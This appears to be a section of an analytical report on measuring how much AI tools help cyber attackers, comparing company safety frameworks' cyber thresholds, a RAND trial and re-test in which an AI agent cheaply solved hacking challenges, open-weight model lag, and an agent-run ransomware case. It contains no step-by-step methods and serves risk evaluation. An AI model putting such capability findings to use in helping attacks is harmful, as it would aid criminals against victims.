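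Tools that can replace each other cause a related problem. Suppose two free AI tools each cut the cost of an attack from $300 to $240, and the only alternative is working by hand. If one disappears, attackers switch to the other at the same cost, so each tool has a marginal uplift of zero. If both disappear, the attacker in the earlier example drops from 12.5 attacks a month to 10. Together the tools therefore increase attacks by a quarter, even though their individual uplifts add up to zero.

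The 63% gain requires every tool to speed up the whole attack. If all ten tools act only on stages that take up 30% of the labour, and each makes those stages 5% faster, the stages become 63% faster but the attacker carries out only about 13% more attacks. Large cumulative gains are therefore most likely when attackers extend AI from one kind of work to another, for example from writing emails to sorting stolen files.

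Defenders of strict comparison can also reply that no one decides about all ten tools at once. If nine already exist, withholding the tenth prevents only a 5% rise. That is true for a company that makes only the tenth, but it is a poor excuse for one that made several of the others, because comparing each model with the company's previous one hides most of what the company has added.

### How AI companies define cyber uplift

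AI companies use these comparisons to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and their current policies handle them in quite different ways.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two baselines. The first, given in a footnote, is a world without generative AI. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with that world. The second baseline is other companies' public models, which Google may also consider when deciding whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold. Google reasons that the release probably adds little risk if another model is just as capable and has few safeguards.

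This makes sense for one company, but if every company does it, each release makes the next look harmless. Google acknowledges part of the problem by saying that some of its safeguards reduce risk to society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. Its April 2026 update also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe. These thresholds cover weapons, AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), but not cyber attacks.

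OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, sorts models into three tiers of cyber attack capability. A first-tier model gives help equivalent to that available from public resources, or material help with known methods. A second-tier model gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A third-tier model can attack well-defended systems in new ways without human help.

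The second tier comes closest to describing throughput uplift. But OpenAI's examples of it include technical novelty as well as a higher volume of attacks, and a mediocre tool might add only volume. The framework also covers only severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A gang that goes from 100 to 125 thefts a year, at $50,000 each, causes an extra $1.25 million in damage a year. If 800 gangs did the same, the extra damage would reach $1 billion a year, but each incident would still account for only $50,000.

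OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but the cyber tiers have no baseline year. "Publicly available resources" improve whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so a 2026 model could match the resources available that year and still help attackers far more than anything public in 2021.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has an older set of thresholds. The company doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI defines that level by what the model can do, such as finding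 and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, regardless of what other tools can do, so the definition has no baseline.

The main table in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but has no cyber threshold. The policy deals only with catastrophic risks and leaves others to separate documents. Still, it is the most explicit of these policies about the weakness of marginal arguments, which hold that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the added risk is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report.

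Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development. The same problem arises when ten companies each release a tool, since no single company can prevent the cumulative change by holding back its own model.

Meta has loosened a particularly strict test. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, the earlier version of its policy, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Hardly any tool could meet that condition if an attacker could get the same result by hiring people or using another model. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now uses "substantially contribute" in its general definition of the thresholds. A tool can contribute substantially even if attackers have alternatives, although the scenario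 must still be catastrophic.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | No generative AI, then other public models when deciding on release |
| OpenAI | Three tiers, from help equal to public resources to autonomous attacks | Public resources in the first tier, with no fixed year |
| Anthropic | None in the policy's main table | Other companies' models, if it uses a marginal argument |
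| Meta | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | No requirement in the general definition that the model be the only means |

A tool that makes thousands of ordinary fraudsters 5% faster would probably not trigger any of these thresholds. The companies wrote them to prevent disasters, so staying below a threshold is no evidence that a tool adds little to everyday cybercrime. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends looking for bottlenecks in cyber operations where AI could provide meaningful uplift. That advice would cover more of the problem if companies also applied it to non-technical work such as negotiating with victims.

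### RAND's re-test

Tools can improve so fast that a result is out of date by the time people read it. In the original RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without a 2025 chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

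| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | RAND runs the trial with people and chatbots |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| 28 May 2026 | RAND publishes the trial |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comes out |
| 25 June 2026 | RAND publishes the re-test |

When the trial's results appeared, a model that could solve the challenges had already been on sale for about three months. The finding that chatbots gave people little help was still correct, but it no longer described the best tools an attacker could buy.

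An agent that can do several hours of technical work for $20 may also be cheaper than hiring a specialist, at least on targets like RAND's. A professional tester cost $60 an hour in one of the earlier studies, so $20 would pay for 20 minutes.

Those targets were easy in that they were deliberately vulnerable systems that did not respond to attacks, and no defenders were watching for an intruder or trying to lock one out. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, although such tests are much more complicated and expensive to set up. They also point out that AI may help defenders, which a test of attacks alone cannot show.

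The re-test didn't measure uplift directly either, because it had no new participants and no control group. The models had improved since the trial, and an agent now carried out the work itself where a chatbot had only given advice, so the re-test can't separate the effects of these two changes. One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target, so some of the reported times and costs may be lower than they would be on an untouched system.

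Many established attackers could already get into a neglected system or pay someone who could, so their gain is the time and money the agent saves. The change is larger for novices, because they previously had no practical way to complete the harder challenges.

### How quickly free tools catch up

RAND used commercial models, whose developers can monitor and ban users. Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models, but those are less capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts their lag behind closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. The best open-weight model in this comparison, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had half a year earlier.

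The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the later, higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a technical person without security experience could solve to those for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier and was also in RAND's re-test. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. Like RAND's challenges, the simulated network had no active defenders.

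These results also show how the baseline affects the answer. GLM-5.2 added no ability on the short tasks compared with Opus 4.6. But on tasks that both models always solved, it cost $6.12 per task, 60% less than the $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, so the real costs may differ. Even if an open-weight model doesn't improve an attacker's skill, it may still give them a cheaper tool that nobody can take away.

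A model half a year behind the best can still do work that used to require a specialist. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Both measurements found a clear gap between smaller open models and the leading companies' models, so Schneier on Security goes too far in calling the smaller models, especially groups of them working together, just as good. The gap gives defenders some time to prepare, but the smaller models reach any given level of ability within months of the leading ones.

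Criminals may need longer than that to make use of a new open-weight model. Axios reported in July 2026 that three barriers to criminal use were starting to fall: restricted access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change methods that already worked. But Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that attackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required technical expertise and a lot of computing power.

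The same article describes JadePuffer, an attack in which, according to the security company Sysdig, one person used AI agents for most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim. Walton pointed out that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attack hadn't encrypted the data recoverably. If the address was invented, the attacker could not have collected any money, but the victim would still have suffered the damage.

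### How long evidence about weak tools stays valid

In mid-2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Some kinds of evidence become outdated faster than others.

A finding that a tool can't do something goes out of date sooner than a finding that it helps, because the next version may be able to do it. If a flawed assistant saves a fraudster three hours a week in 2026, the fraudster can keep using it in 2027, so three hours is a rough minimum for what later tools will save. The saving would shrink only if the developer blocked this use or defenders learned to stop the attacks.

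The lag between leading and open-weight models can be used to estimate when old results become relevant to free tools. RAND's trial used leading models released in 2025, the newest in August. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models would have caught up with the newest of them between about February and June 2026. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence about free chatbots in the first half of 2026, even though the best commercial tools had moved on. Adding six to seven months to the release date of Opus 4.6 suggests that free models could match the re-test by August or September 2026. This is only an estimate, because the lag varies between tasks and a model with similar average scores may not solve the same challenges.

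Evidence about criminal businesses probably stays relevant longer than evidence about software, because a better coding model doesn't fix a shortage of people willing to move stolen money. But some non-technical bottlenecks may also change quickly. JadePuffer's agents handled a negotiation, though perhaps badly, and language models already sort files for legitimate companies, which is the same work as sorting stolen ones.

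Comparisons with no AI will become harder as fewer people are used to working without it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by keeping the results of people who worked without AI and running new tools on the same tasks, as RAND did. Repeating such a test with every major release would be a cheap way to find out when an old negative result no longer holds and when a new trial with people is worth the expense.
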